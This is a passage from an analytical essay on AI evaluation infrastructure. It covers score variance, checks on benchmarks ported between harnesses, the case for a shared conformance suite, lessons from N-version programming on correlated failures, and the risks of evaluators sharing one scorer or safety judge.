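The suite would also have to keep the model's numerical precision constant. Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of their three models in 54 paired runs. The score typically moved by 1.7 points, but by 20.7 in the worst case. The ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, so rankings may hold even when a change in precision makes individual scores useless for checking a harness.

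Agent scores need a wider tolerance. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tool-using tasks, its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The range tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation of 5.4 points is a better guide. At that level, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2). Part of this variation came from the scorer, which had a language model write new criteria for every task on every run. Reusing the same criteria would remove that part, and averaging several runs would reduce the rest.

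### Checks on ported benchmarks

The nearest existing practice is to check that a benchmark gives the same scores after someone ports it to another harness. Harbor's developers have ported more than 80 benchmarks. For each one, they run the same agent and model on the original and the port, by default three times each, with matching prompts and settings. They accept the port if the average scores agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. Otherwise, they debug it and repeat the comparison.

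Harbor's *SWE-bench Verified* lists several comparisons for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. In one, the official score was 56.3% and Harbor's was 54.5%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Others were indirect. The developers of an older port compared it with the original, and Harbor's developers then compared Harbor with the older port, using different agents and models. Small differences could add up across these steps without any single comparison looking wrong.

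Cost limits how thoroughly ports of safety benchmarks are checked. For StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, Shi and colleagues compared the port with the original on 150 of 12,207 tasks, covering three of the 39 jailbreak methods. For CyberGym, which asks agents to trigger known security flaws, they compared 10 of 1,507 tasks, so a single task moves the score by 10 points. These samples can reveal a badly broken port but not a fault confined to one jailbreak method.

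A faithful port also reproduces the original's errors. When Shi and colleagues' reviewers examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. Some faults came from porting, as in GAIA2, but others were in the original benchmarks. One SWE-bench Pro task required particular log messages that were not in its instructions.

Inspect Evals checks less strictly. It prefers benchmarks with a published result for at least one leading model, so that reviewers can see whether the Inspect version performs similarly, and it asks contributors to explain any discrepancy. But it no longer accepts code for new benchmarks. Authors now keep the code themselves and add an entry to a register, and Inspect Evals offers its former coding standards only as advice. The quality of new ports will therefore depend more on their authors.

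Both projects bring many benchmarks into a single harness, so neither is a conformance suite for rival harnesses. Every Eval Ever records results from several harnesses but does not test the harnesses. There seems to be no public suite that tests whether Inspect, lm-eval, HELM and Moonshot reproduce the same prompts and marks. Shi and colleagues and Batzner and colleagues both review existing evaluation software and mention no such suite, though a private or little-known one could exist.

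### Shared tests and shared blind spots

The strongest argument against such a suite is that evaluators who share it will share its blind spots. Two institutes that reach the same result with separate methods give a government better evidence than two that relied on the same expected scores. Evaluators are already giving up some independence. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the safety-testing group Apollo Research moved to UK AISI's harness, Inspect, because porting its tests for partners had been painful and it preferred one robust implementation to several parallel ones. It hoped other evaluators would converge on Inspect too.

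How much independence do separate teams have to lose? Software engineers studied this question in the 1980s because of N-version programming, a method in which several teams write the same program and a voter accepts the majority's output. The method is most valuable if the programs fail independently. If each of 27 programs fails on one input in 1,000, for example, independence predicts that two or more will fail together with probability

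1 − 0.999²⁷ − 27 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁶ ≈ 0.00035

or on about 345 inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written from one specification. The programmers came from two universities and did not communicate, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the programs as individually extremely reliable. But two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence predicted, and the difference was statistically significant. Later researchers traced such shared failures to ambiguous specifications, similar designs and common habits.

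Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that some critics had made inaccurate statements about it. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis, a co-inventor of the method, said organizers should not only hire separate teams but also isolate them and require them to work in different ways. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) cites theory and experiments that cast doubt on whether versions fail independently, but also a 2003 study of many program versions that reached the opposite conclusion. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish such independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

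A second program can still be useful when its failures correlate with the first's. Suppose two programs each fail on 1,000 inputs in a million and fail together on 50. That is 50 times what independence predicts, but comparing their outputs still exposes 95% of each program's failures. Knight and Leveson's result is a strong reason not to multiply failure rates together, but much less of a reason to forgo a second program.

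AI evaluators can measure how often separately written programs make the same errors more easily than aircraft engineers can, because errors in test harnesses are far more common. If two parsers each misread 5% of 4,000 labelled replies and their errors are independent, they should share about 10 errors. If they share 60, comparing their outputs will miss 30% of each parser's errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a method for testing whether programs written by language models fail together more often than chance, and whether varying the model, programming language or prompt reduces shared failures. Evaluators could apply it to harnesses that agents write.

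A suite could reduce shared errors or increase them. Where a benchmark's instructions are ambiguous, separate teams may already make the same mistake, and a carefully chosen expected mark would correct all of them. An incorrect one would spread an error to teams that had avoided it.

### Sharing the mechanical layers only

Supporters of a suite can reply that evaluators need to share only the mechanical layers. Each could keep its own threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), prompts, and methods of elicitation (bringing out what a model can do). This works well for hashes, prompt templates and answer parsers. Two institutes gain nothing from misreading "The answer is (B), not A" in different ways. If they agree on the parser, any remaining gap between their results is better evidence about their prompts or the model.

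The division is less clear for agents and judges. An agent test's expected final state may reflect a view of what counts as harm, such as whether an agent has failed if it starts a dangerous task and then asks for clarification. Judge labels reflect such a view even more directly. An institute worried about disinformation may count any usable fake news story as harmful, while one worried about weapons may ignore it. If both had to match the same labels, they would also have to adopt the same threat model.

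Permitting diversity in a suite is also not enough to preserve it. In Wan and colleagues' review, 53 of the 76 papers reused an existing list of risks and only four proposed a new one, although no suite required this. Reusing a list takes less work than writing one. A suite that makes existing benchmarks easier to run could strengthen that habit, so its funders should also fund new threat models.

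Sharing a scorer can make evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous behaviour, even if they use different prompts. Suppose three evaluators use different prompts, each with an independent 60% chance of provoking the behaviour. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Suppose also that each evaluator's scorer has a 20% chance of failing to recognize the behaviour. If the scorers are separate and fail independently, each evaluator detects the behaviour with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.52³, or 85.9%. If the evaluators share one scorer, with a 20% chance that it fails for all of them, the chance falls to 0.8 × 93.6%, or 74.9%.

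Sharing a scorer should make it better, because more people check it. A shared scorer is better than separate ones once its failure rate is below about 8%. The true threshold is probably higher, since Knight and Leveson's result suggests that separate scorers would not fail independently. A parser tested on public fixtures should get well below 8% on ordinary replies. Safety judges do not reliably do so yet. The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of the replies that a researcher in Wan and colleagues' study labelled harmful. Evaluators would do better to keep different judges and publish each one's misses and false alarms on the same labelled replies.
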